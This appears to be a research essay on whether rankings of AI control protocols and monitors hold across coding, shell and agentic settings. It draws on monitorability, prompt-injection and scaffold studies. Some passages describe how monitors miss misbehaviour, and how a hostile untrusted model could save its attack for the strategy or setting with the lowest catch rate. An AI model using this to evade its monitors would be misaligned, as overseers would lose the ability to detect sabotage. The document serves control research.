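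G-mean² can still rank monitors in the wrong order for a particular use. A monitor with a 95% catch rate and a 30% false-alarm rate scores 0.67, while one with a 60% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.59. A developer who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of cases could not use the first monitor at the threshold that gives those rates. A ranking by g-mean² on short tasks may therefore be of little use for choosing a monitor for long sessions, where the developer needs a very low false-alarm rate per action.

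OpenAI reports that reading the reasoning was substantially more effective than watching actions and answers alone in "almost every setting". Its summary does not give the number of settings where this held or name the exceptions. The exceptions matter because an average can hide them. If reading the reasoning led by 20 points in 21 environments and trailed by 10 in the other three, its average lead would still be about 16 points, and a developer who relied on that average would choose the worse monitor for work resembling those three.

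*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for each environment in the part of the suite that OpenAI released. The monitors read only GPT-5.4's reasoning, so the results do not show where monitoring its actions would have worked better. There might be an exception in Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. OpenAI found very low monitorability there, though a monitor that sees only actions may do no better.

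The advantage of reading a model's reasoning also depended on the monitor. When OpenAI let monitors checking its o4-mini model reason for longer, their scores rose faster if they could read o4-mini's reasoning than if they saw only its actions and answers. Reading the reasoning may therefore help a weak trusted model less than it helps the strong monitors that give the best results.

### Problems with the monitoring tests

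Some published criticism concerns the intervention tests. A model may give the hinted answer because of the hint, or because it would have given that answer anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that testers generally cannot identify which outcomes the intervention caused and can only estimate a proportion. If a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, the hint accounts for at least (50 − 20)/50 = 60% of those answers in the hinted runs, but testers cannot tell which ones. They therefore have no correct label for an individual run to check the monitor against.

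Guan and colleagues also found a problem caused by noise in their original method, which kept every question on which the intervention appeared to have a positive effect. Even if there were no real effect, about half the questions would pass by chance. In an evaluation of whether models deliberately give wrong answers, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run, but most of the apparent cases of deliberate wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs on each question to decide whether to keep it and the other 40% to calculate its score, for the same reason that fresh trials give a fairer estimate of a winning method's lead. Under the new rule, too few questions qualify late in that training run for them to report a score.

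Filtering also leaves different models with different questions, since a hint that sways one model may not sway another. A ranking of models by monitorability may therefore partly reflect which questions remained. Comparing a monitor that reads reasoning with one that watches actions is less affected by this problem, provided both judge the same runs of the same model.

Critics also object that only the outcome tests directly measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. The intervention and process tests measure whether a model mentions what influenced it or writes down the steps it took, and a monitor could be good at spotting these without being good at spotting sabotage. The outcome tests depend on accurate labels. In some coding tasks, the suite counts any solution that passes a task's tests as cheating, because the requirements are supposed to be impossible to meet. Some of them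 are achievable, so an honest solution can be labelled as cheating. A monitor that reads the reasoning and correctly concludes that the model was honest would then lose points, which could make the advantage of monitoring reasoning over monitoring actions look smaller than it is.

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may increasingly recognise them as tests, and that the results may not apply to misbehaviour in real use. These problems make it harder to know how far the order holds beyond the 24 environments, but they give no strong reason to think that watching actions alone is usually better.

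### A new model can change the order

The order may also depend on the generation of the model being overseen. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found in two large training runs that further training did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use, but warned that this might change at a larger scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

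That statement does not show that watching actions now works better than reading the reasoning. But a model that writes less informative reasoning may still act just as visibly, so the two kinds of monitor's scores can fall by different amounts. If reading the reasoning scored 0.75 on an older model and watching actions scored 0.60, a fall of 0.2 in the first score alone would reverse the order, even with the same tasks, monitoring model and measure. A ranking from the previous generation of models would then be out of date even for a developer whose kind of work had not changed.

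## Do rankings of AI agents and security tools carry over from one test to another?

Researchers often run the same AI agents through several tests, so agents offer good evidence on whether rankings transfer. Most of these comparisons rank models, whereas a developer choosing a control protocol is ranking procedures built around the same models. The few studies that do compare procedures are the closest to a comparison of protocols.

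### One set of models, four safety tests

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks of agent safety:

- AgentHarm asks whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks for its user.
- AgentDojo asks whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in material it reads while working.
- InjecAgent tests the same risk with different cases.
- ODCV-Bench asks whether an agent under pressure to meet a target will break ethical, legal or safety rules.

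The four rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), below the 0.25 or so expected by chance. If *m* is the number of rankings and there are no ties, W also gives the average Spearman correlation between pairs of them:

average ρ = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1) = (0.4 − 1) / 3 = −0.2.

The unsafe rates of five of the models show how large some of the reversals were.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
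|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 had the lowest unsafe rate of the twelve models on AgentDojo, but its unsafe rate was 70 percentage points above the best model's on AgentHarm and 55 points above the best model's on ODCV-Bench.

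These results provide little evidence about whether rankings carry over between tests of a single risk, because the benchmarks measure different things. Refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring a hidden instruction in an email are separate abilities, and a model can easily have only one. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores on AgentDojo to highly capable models following every instruction they meet, including the planted ones. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench ranked the models in roughly opposite orders, with a tau of −0.53, although this result is not significant after correction for the six pairs of benchmarks compared.

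AgentDojo and InjecAgent would have made the most useful pair, since both test hidden instructions, but ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues also had to calculate W without Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a substantial InjecAgent score, because it had not completed AgentHarm. Of the remaining eleven models, ten tied at zero on InjecAgent and the other failed one case out of 50.

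The low agreement remains even without InjecAgent's nearly empty ranking. Calculating W from the published, rounded scores on the other three benchmarks gives about 0.19, still below the 0.33 expected by chance. But AgentHarm doesn't separate the models well either, since ten of the eleven scored between 4% and 20% on 50 tasks. The 95% interval is 1% to 13% for a score of 4%, and 4% to 21% for a score of 10%, so much of the order among those ten could be due to chance.

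Within AgentDojo, by contrast, model rankings agreed closely across four simulated areas of work (banking, travel, a Slack messaging service and a general office workspace), with a tau between 0.76 and 0.92 for each pair of areas. Leaving ties aside, only 4% to 12% of pairs of models changed order from one area to another. Rankings in a fifth area agreed less well, with a tau of about 0.38, but only five models completed it.

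Moving from banking to travel changed the content of the work but kept the risk, the scoring and the models the same. The models' average unsafe rates also ranged from 40% to 100%, so small changes could not reorder many of them. This is good evidence that a ranking of control protocols could survive a switch from one kind of coding task to another when the protocols are far apart. It is weaker evidence about a move to shell sessions, because that move changes more than the content of the work and the leading protocols may be only a few points apart.

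### From single questions to interactive work

Tests of agents' ability rather than safety show a similar range. Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues (2026), compared rankings across six dissimilar benchmarks. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, the rank correlations between them ran from 0.32 to 0.85, and Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agent designs suit particular kinds of task and do not generalise robustly. If these are Spearman correlations and the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of pairs of agents would swap order between benchmarks at the low end and 17% at the high end, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

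*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, is more relevant to the difference between judging one answer and supervising a session. It contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos from agents' work, such as where an agent should tap next on a phone screen. The model answers once and its answer isn't carried out, so the test takes far fewer resources than letting an agent act.

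Gupta and colleagues ranked 12 models on the spatial-planning questions and on SpatialWorld, where models act in a simulated environment and have to deal with the results of their actions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.895. The questions, which are cheaper to run, would have been a good guide to the SpatialWorld ranking, even though they need only single answers rather than a whole course of action.

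Agreement was weaker for AgentVQA questions from other areas, such as web browsing and games. AgentVQA's overall ranking also agreed less well with three general tests of models' knowledge and visual reasoning (correlations of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44). Some of that disagreement may be noise, because Gupta and colleagues sampled only 150 to 250 questions from each general test. The pattern still suggests that testing the same skill matters more than using the same format. SpatialWorld had a very different format from the spatial-planning questions, yet agreed with them better than general tests that also set one question at a time did.

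Different models came first in different areas of AgentVQA, but choosing the wrong leader lowered scores only modestly. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average of 22 models and ranked first in games, spatial planning and robotics. It scored 6.5 points below the best model in web browsing and 5.5 points below the best in first-person videos. In robotics, the best web-browsing model scored 7 points below Gemini, while a randomly chosen model would score about 15 points below it on average.

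Rankings of control protocols probably won't carry over as well as this one did. The 12 models differed widely in ability, and a model that misreads a room in a picture will also misread it when walking through it. Protocols often share the same trusted and untrusted models, which removes most of the differences in ability that kept this ranking stable. The questions and the simulator also both measured task success, without an opponent or false alarms that added up over a session.

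### A competition with a hidden test

The competition for industrial maintenance agents, whose public and hidden rankings came up earlier, is closer to a comparison of protocols because every entrant used the same model. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Of the 149 registered teams, only 11 completed everything needed for a final rank.

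All entries used Llama 3 70B. On the planning track, teams could change how the system asked for a plan but not the code that carried it out. On the execution track, the planning prompt was fixed, and teams changed how the system ran the steps, passed information between them and recovered from errors. Patel and colleagues found that the best execution entries they could examine mostly added safeguards, such as cleaning up bad outputs and falling back on another answer when a step failed. These changes resemble the choices in a control protocol, but they protect against mistakes rather than sabotage.

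Each team could see its scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about types of equipment not included in the public ones.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

On the planning track, the average fell by 11 points, but the ranking held moderately well. On the execution track, the average hardly changed, but there was no sign that the ranking carried over. Comparing only the averages would have made the execution test look more reliable.

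The leader on the public execution test scored 72.7% there and 45.5% on the hidden test. Two other teams rose from 45.5% on the public test to 63.6% on the hidden one. The public leader therefore finished at least 18 points behind the best entry on the hidden test, where an entry picked at random would have scored about 8 points higher than the leader on average.

The execution result is much less certain than those figures make it sound, because the correlation rests on only 13 entries and has a wide interval. Most scores also move in steps of about nine points, because each scenario is one eleventh of the total. If a system completes 60% of scenarios on average and its results are independent, its score on a set of 11 has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The difference between its scores on two such sets has a standard deviation of 21 points. A drop of 27 points or a rise of 18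 is then unremarkable even if the system is equally good at both sets. (The true noise in the comparison between teams is probably smaller, since all teams faced the same scenarios and an unusually hard set would lower everyone's score.)

The public test was also too coarse to separate the best planning entries. One that closely matched the organisers' starting template scored 72.7%, the same as an entry with a prompt about 12 times as long. On the hidden test, the entry with the longer prompt scored nine points higher, a difference of one scenario. The organisers sent each team's highest-scoring public entry to the hidden test, so lucky public scores may account for part of the 11-point fall in planning scores.

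The final ranking also depended on the scoring formula. The formula weighted planning at 40% and execution at 60%, and the winning team led by 0.2 points. The runner-up would have won if execution had been weighted below about 56%. Semantic similarity was supposed to make up a tenth of each track's score, but it was measured from 0 to 1 while the other measures ran from 0 to 100, so it contributed almost nothing. Correcting the scale would have swapped first place with second and third with fourth. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales and found that the official winner came first in only 44% of them. The average tau between the official ranking and the alternatives was 0.61.

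None of those 80 rankings required rerunning any system. The ranking of control protocols could change in the same way whenever testers combine safety and usefulness into one number.

### When the test changes along with the agent

Testers can also change the format of a question without meaning to. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) examined how a scaffold affects models' safety scores. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by managing its prompts, tools and intermediate results. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance, and the study includes 60,112 scored answers. Six models took four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

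The models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold includes a round of review and revision. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls, and combines the answers.

Overall, the share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop from direct questions to map-reduce may not mean that dividing work among agents makes models less safe, because most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice and the software usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. In a sample of map-reduce runs, markers of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 original inputs, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that worked on the parts. Those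 calls were in effect answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to use their work to choose between options those calls had not been given.

Gringras tested this explanation by restoring the options for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
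| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models and none of it for Llama 4. Across all five, it recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. Map-reduce had lifted Llama 4 above Mistral and DeepSeek, reversing the order of two of the ten pairs of models. Restoring the options put Mistral back ahead of Llama 4 and left DeepSeek only two answers behind Llama 4.

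Much of the apparent loss of safety was therefore an artefact of how the test worked. The exact share is uncertain, because the repaired prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may have raised scores by itself. A developer who uses map-reduce for multiple-choice questions would still see the drop in scores, but the drop does not show that the models became less safe in general.

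The sycophancy benchmark shows how much format can change a ranking even when the question is not split. Gringras gave five models the same 70 items in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 29% |

On the same items, GPT-5.2 led by 15 points in one format and trailed by 15 in the other. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones, so the change could come from the format, the scoring or both. Gringras found that scoring alone can make a large difference, since a simpler keyword-based method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings on the benchmark of needless refusals.

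An average can also hide changes in ranking that are unrelated to missing options. Five of the six models have results on all four benchmarks, and their overall shares of safe answers were as follows.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
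| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

The multi-agent scaffold changed the overall average by less than a point, which falls within the range that Gringras had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent to no change. Yet it reversed four of the ten pairs, as many as map-reduce did. Llama 4 gained 3.8 points and GPT-5.2 lost 3.9, which cancels out in an average but is easily enough to reorder models that started only a few points apart. Opus 4.6 remained first throughout, though under map-reduce its lead shrank from 12 points to less than two. (Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software and asks for an independent replication, since this could have favoured it in ways that are hard to detect.)

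An earlier version of the study overstated what such changes mean. According to a summary on the project's website, Gringras reported that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks", with a reliability of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised paper puts the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. With so few models and benchmarks, the data are consistent with a combined ranking that is anywhere from worthless to very good.

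A scaffold, like a control protocol, is a procedure around a model, so the ranking of scaffolds is perhaps the most relevant part of the study. That ranking depended on the benchmark. On truthfulness, the multi-agent scaffold scored highest at 87.6%, direct questions scored 83.5%, and map-reduce scored lowest at 64.2%. On needless refusals, map-reduce did better than direct questions. Even within the bias benchmark, the multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% where the right answer was that the passage does not say, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage gave the answer. A procedure that makes a model more cautious will do well on questions where caution is correct. Similarly, a protocol's rank could depend on how much of the honest work in a setting looks suspicious.

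Someone adapting a coding test to shell sessions could easily repeat the map-reduce problem. The new software might truncate long outputs, omit the user's original request from the monitor's input, or fail to recognise a verdict in an unexpected format. Any of these would lower the score of a protocol that relies on the missing information without affecting other protocols. Testers can check for this by recording what each model received, restoring anything missing and running the comparison again. They can also score the same sessions in a second way. If the original ranking returns, the change of setting didn't cause the reversal.

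### Tools that look for hostile or flawed code

Computer security has a longer history of scores that dropped sharply under better testing. Its detection tools do much the same job as a monitor on coding tasks, which must decide whether a program is harmful.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, re-examined classifiers that label Android apps as malware or harmless. Published results were as high as 0.99 on the F1 score, which combines the catch rate *c* with precision *p*, the share of alarms that are real:

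F1 = 2*pc* / (*p* + *c*).

Many earlier tests mixed old and new apps at random before dividing them into training and test sets, so a classifier could learn from malware newer than the apps it was supposed to detect. Some tests also contained a much larger share of malware than the classifier would meet in use. Pendlebury and colleagues tested three classifiers on 129,000 apps from three years, training only on older apps and using a realistic share of malware. They confirmed that the earlier results had been inflated.

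Changing the share of malware in a test can change how classifiers rank by F1, even if the classifiers behave the same way. Suppose one classifier catches 95% of malware and flags 10% of harmless apps, while another catches 80% and flags 1%.

| Share of apps that are malware | F1, sensitive classifier | F1, cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Testing on newer apps can also reorder classifiers, because some lose accuracy faster than others. If one starts at 90% and loses three points a month, while another starts at 80% and loses one point a month, the second overtakes the first after five months. Testing on a random mix of old and new apps would hide this. Monitors for control protocols could also lose accuracy at different rates as developers replace the untrusted model.

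*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found related problems in tests of tools that look for security flaws in source code. In older datasets, many functions labelled as flawed were harmless, and copies of the same code appeared in both the training and test sets. For their new dataset, PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues used stricter labelling, removed duplicates and split the data by date. One model with seven billion parameters had an F1 score of 68% on an older dataset, BigVul, and 3% on PrimeVul. In the most demanding tests, GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing. These models are several generations old, so the figures don't show how well current ones detect flaws.

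Both studies give much stronger evidence that scores are inflated than that rankings change. TESSERACT compared only three classifiers, and models that all score close to guessing can't be ranked reliably. But errors in test data can also distort a ranking if they help some tools more than others. A tool that memorises code benefits from duplicates, while one that reasons about what the code does may lose points for correctly calling a mislabelled function harmless. Testing both on cleaner data could reverse their order.

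The same could happen to monitors on coding tasks. If a developer tunes one monitor on attacks that closely resemble those in the test, it will have an advantage that disappears in shell sessions, where the attacks look different. A resulting reversal in the ranking would suggest that the original ranking was wrong even for coding tasks. Testing the monitors on new coding attacks from another source would show whether this had happened, without requiring shell sessions.

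### Which of these cases resemble control protocols?

Rankings held best when they compared very different models on tests that measured the same property, as with AgentDojo's areas of work and the spatial-planning questions. There was little reason to expect agreement between tests of different risks, such as those Li and colleagues compared. The table shows each comparison beside its nearest equivalent for control protocols.

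| Comparison | Agreement | Nearest equivalent for control protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of work within AgentDojo | τ from 0.76 to 0.92 | New tasks in the same setting |
| Spatial questions and interactive work | ρ = 0.895 | Single answers and whole sessions, without an opponent |
| Planning entries, public and hidden | ρ = 0.69 | Different instructions for the same model on new tasks |
| Execution entries, public and hidden | ρ = −0.13 | Different safeguards around the same model on new tasks |
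| Direct questions and map-reduce | 4 of 10 pairs reversed | A change in what the models are shown |
| Four agent-safety benchmarks | W = 0.10 | A change in the kind of harm |

Moving from coding to shell sessions doesn't change the purpose of the test, since a protocol still has to stop harm and let honest work through. In that respect, the move resembles the comparisons near the top of the table. But control protocols also resemble the competition entries, because they are different ways of using the same models, and the differences between them may be small compared with the noise. Large differences between protocols will therefore probably carry over more often than small ones, and the order of protocols with similar scores will probably be fairly unpredictable.

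The evidence is too thin to conclude that rankings of procedures are less stable than rankings of models. The planning entries were procedures too, and their order held reasonably well. The execution entries may have shown no stable order because they were nearly equally good, or because 11 scenarios were too few to reveal one. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would have helped distinguish these explanations, with much less work than inventing a new setting.

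All these comparisons also lacked an opponent that could study each system and choose the attack most likely to beat it, which matters a great deal for control protocols. AgentDojo comes closest because it contains attacks, but Li and colleagues did not tailor them to each model. Rankings of image classifiers looked more settled before Croce and Hein attacked the classifiers harder, and the agreement between AgentDojo's areas of work could be just as fragile against an opponent that adapts.

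## What test would settle the question, and what should a developer do until then?

A protocol may rank first in a test because it is generally good or because it suits that kind of work, and a single ranking can't show which. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour, offers a way to separate these explanations by testing the same candidates under several conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies the theory to leaderboards of AI agents. By the same reasoning, an experiment on control protocols would have to measure how the same protocols perform in both coding tasks and shell or agentic settings.

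### Lasting differences and local ones

If testers run every protocol in every setting, the scores will vary for several reasons. A hard setting may lower every protocol's score equally without changing the ranking. Some protocols are better in every setting, and a general ranking should capture those differences. Others do well only in certain settings, which statisticians call an interaction, and this can change the ranking from one setting to the next. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how AI benchmarks relate to each other, therefore counts every interaction between model and benchmark as error when the aim is to rank models across benchmarks.

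A condition can have almost no average effect and still change a ranking. Gringras found that the choice of scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent) explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Yet on the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The theory summarises all this as a reliability between 0 and 1. With *V* for a variance,

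reliability = *V*(lasting) / (*V*(lasting) + *V*(error)).

This equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the lasting differences. For models that testers run on *n* tasks through each of *m* scaffolds,

*V*(error) = *V*(model × task)/*n* + *V*(model × scaffold)/*m* + *V*(residual)/(*nm*).

More tasks shrink the first and last terms but do nothing to the middle one, which only more scaffolds can reduce.

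*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates these variances mainly from nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark, for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold. In the same runs, it was between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models regardless of scaffold. Reliability is lower for models because a model's advantage with one particular scaffold then counts as error.

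A ranking of protocols on coding tasks can be very precise, like the ranking of fixed pairs, but a ranking meant to hold in any setting is more like the ranking of models. If testers rerun a coding comparison and get the same order, they have shown only that the order is stable on coding tasks.

Adding more tasks of a similar kind would hardly have made the model rankings more reliable. An unlimited number would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

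These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. The pooled estimates of the models' lasting ability matched rankings from four outside benchmarks better than a plain average of scores did, with an average τ of 0.79 compared with 0.46. However, three of those four checks had only six or seven models.

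### The same formula for protocols

Protocols can take the place of models in the formula, and settings the place of scaffolds. Each task belongs to one setting, so the interaction between protocol and task becomes part of the residual. With *s* settings and *t* tasks in each,

reliability = *V*(protocol) / (*V*(protocol) + *V*(protocol × setting)/*s* + *V*(residual)/(*st*)).

Suppose the variance between protocols is 1, the variance from the interaction of protocol and setting is 0.8, and the residual variance is 3.29. The first two values are invented. The third is π²/3, the standard variance assigned to chance in pass-or-fail results on the log-odds scale, which the formula uses. With these values, if one protocol stops 80% of attacks, a protocol one standard deviation better stops about 92%.

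| Design | Total tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, 200 tasks | 200 | 0.55 |
| One setting, unlimited tasks | unlimited | 0.56 |
| Two settings, 100 tasks each | 200 | 0.71 |
| Four settings, 50 tasks each | 200 | 0.82 |
| Four settings, 5 tasks each | 20 | 0.73 |

Twenty tasks spread over four settings give a more reliable general ranking than any number of tasks in one.

However, the 0.82 measures how well the test recovers the protocols' average order across all settings of this sort, while a developer needs their order in one setting. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a ranking from one setting would get about 31% of pairs wrong in a new one, and a ranking from four settings would get 26% wrong. Even perfect knowledge of the average order would leave 23% wrong, because the protocols' relative performance varies between settings. Broad testing improves the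 first guess, but with such a large interaction between protocol and setting, it is a poor substitute for a test in the setting where the developer will use the protocol.

If the interaction variance were 0.1 instead of 0.8, testing on 200 coding tasks alone would rank only about 14% of protocol pairs in the wrong order. In this model, whether rankings carry over depends on how large the interaction between protocol and setting is compared with the differences between protocols that persist across settings.

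### Why the opponent needs a minimum

Generalizability theory treats conditions as randomly drawn and estimates a candidate's average performance across them. This is reasonable for tasks, since a hostile model usually doesn't choose which jobs its users give it, but wrong for strategies, because the model chooses the one that works best.

Suppose protocol P stops 95% of attempts with one strategy and 55% with another, while protocol Q stops 70% with either, and that these figures are the same in every setting. P averages 75% and Q averages 70%, so with enough trials, ranking by average would be almost perfectly reliable across settings. But it would put P first, even though a hostile model using the second strategy could beat P 45% of the time and Q only 30%.

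Testers should therefore find each protocol's lowest catch rate in each setting before analysing how those minimums vary between settings. Whether they should also average across settings depends on how the developer uses the model. If the same untrusted model writes code and runs shell sessions under one protocol, it can save its attempt for whichever setting has the lower catch rate, so testers should take the minimum across both.

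### The decisive experiment

The experiment would test the same versions of the same protocols, with the same trusted and untrusted models, on coding tasks, in shell sessions and on long agentic tasks. Each setting needs at least two collections of tasks from independent sources, because testers with only one shell benchmark couldn't distinguish an effect of shell work from a peculiarity of that benchmark. Testers can then compare how closely the rankings agree between the two coding collections with how closely they agree between coding and shell. If moving from coding to shell changes the ranking no more than switching between coding collections does, the ranking has carried over as well as could be expected.

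Testers would adjust each protocol separately in each setting until it let through, say, 95% of honest work, then confirm that figure on fresh honest tasks. They couldn't reuse the threshold from coding, because the same threshold can block far more honest work in a long session.

The opponent is the hardest part to equalise. Each protocol should face attacks designed specifically against it, by the same people or model, with equal time, computing power and knowledge of how the protocol works. Attackers improve with practice, so testers should randomise the order in which attackers face the protocols. Equal time can still produce attacks of unequal strength, as the re-test of image classifiers showed. Testers can reduce this problem by trying every successful strategy against all the protocols, keeping the most effective one for each, and scoring it on fresh trials.

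Fitting the opponent to each protocol requires more runs, because the final attempts differ between protocols and the saving from running identical attempts against all of them largely disappears. Telling a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 attempts per protocol. Five protocols on six collections make 30 combinations, or 8,700 final attempts. Measuring usefulness to within about 2.5 points would take another 300 honest runs per combination, or 9,000 in total. The combined 17,700 runs are fewer than the number behind *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, but they exclude the search for strategies, and long sessions cost much more than short ones.

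A change in one protocol's lead over another involves four scores instead of two, so detecting a 10-point change takes about 580 attempts per protocol in each setting. The two collections together supply that many if they give similar results. With 580 attempts, the 95% interval on the difference between two protocols is about five points either way. Even if two protocols tied, testers could not rule out a difference of four points, so showing that the choice hardly matters would take a larger experiment.

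Testers should commit to an analysis plan before they see any results, so that later corrections are visible. The plan should include the levels of usefulness, the ranking rule and the largest regret they would consider harmless. Gringras did much of this for scaffolds, with blinded scoring, a two-point margin that would count as no change, and a list of 29 choices that another researcher might have made differently. Even so, the questions first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to measure factual recall, so Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control.

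*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a similar crossed design to separate a model's preferences from the effects of the instrument that measures them. It suggests two further precautions. Testers should run their analysis on data with no interaction, to see what the method reports when none exists. If the estimated interaction comes out below zero, which can happen by chance, they should report that the design could not separate it from noise, not that the setting has no effect. Both precautions matter because an estimate from only three settings is very uncertain, as the wide interval around Gringras's combined safety score showed.

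### How much disagreement is too much?

The plan also needs a threshold for calling a ranking unstable. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose judging agent leaderboards by predictive validity, the correlation between the ranking in a test and the ranking outside it. They describe three increasingly hard checks. The first uses held-out scenarios of the same kind, the second ranks agents on all but one category of equipment and tests them on the remaining one, and the third rewords the requests or adds distracting detail. They had not run the full study when they published the thresholds, but they promise to report their position as refuted if the conditions below fail.

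| Condition that would support the claim of instability | Use with a handful of protocols |
|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ is below 0.85 in at least two of the three checks | One swap of neighbours gives 0.8 with four protocols and 0.9 with five |
| Top-three entries leave the top five in at least 10% of splits | Impossible with five protocols or fewer |
| Average score and instability have a correlation above 0.2 | Far too imprecise with five protocols |
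| The top ten by average score and the top ten by a score that penalises instability overlap by less than 0.85 | Needs more than ten protocols |

Only the condition on ρ is usable for a typical comparison of protocols, and its meaning depends on how many protocols are compared. With four protocols, a single swap between two nearly equal ones would count as instability. The overlap condition is easier to meet than it looks, even on a large leaderboard. If one name in a list of ten is replaced, the two lists share nine of 11 distinct names, an overlap of 0.82.

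Noise can also push ρ below a fixed threshold of 0.85 even when nothing about the protocols has changed. A fairer test would compare the agreement between settings with the agreement within a single setting, which the experiment's paired collections make possible.

Leaving out one category at a time suits control protocols well. Testers could rank the protocols on coding and shell sessions, check how well that ranking predicts the one on long agentic tasks, and then repeat the test with each of the other two settings left out. Rewording is less suitable because it doesn't involve searching for the change that hurts a particular system most, although Patel and colleagues call it adversarial. Regret would be a better main criterion than ρ in every check, because a developer can decide that losing three points of safety is tolerable but has no comparable reason to care whether ρ is 0.83 or 0.87.

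### Choosing before the answer is in

A developer who has to choose a protocol now, or whose work differs from anything in the published tests, can retest the leading candidates, hedge against a bad choice, or combine methods.

Retesting the top two protocols in the target setting is the most direct option. Its value depends on how far ahead the leader was. Let *L* be the old lead in points of safety, and suppose that the lead changes in the new setting by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. With *d* = *L*/*s*, the average gain from a retest that always identifies the better of the two is

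*s* × [φ(*d*) − *d*(1 − Φ(*d*))],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *d* and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. If *s* is 10 points:

| Lead in the old setting | Chance that the order reverses | Average gain from retesting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 31% | 2.0 points |
| 10 points | 16% | 0.8 points |
| 20 points | 2% | 0.1 points |

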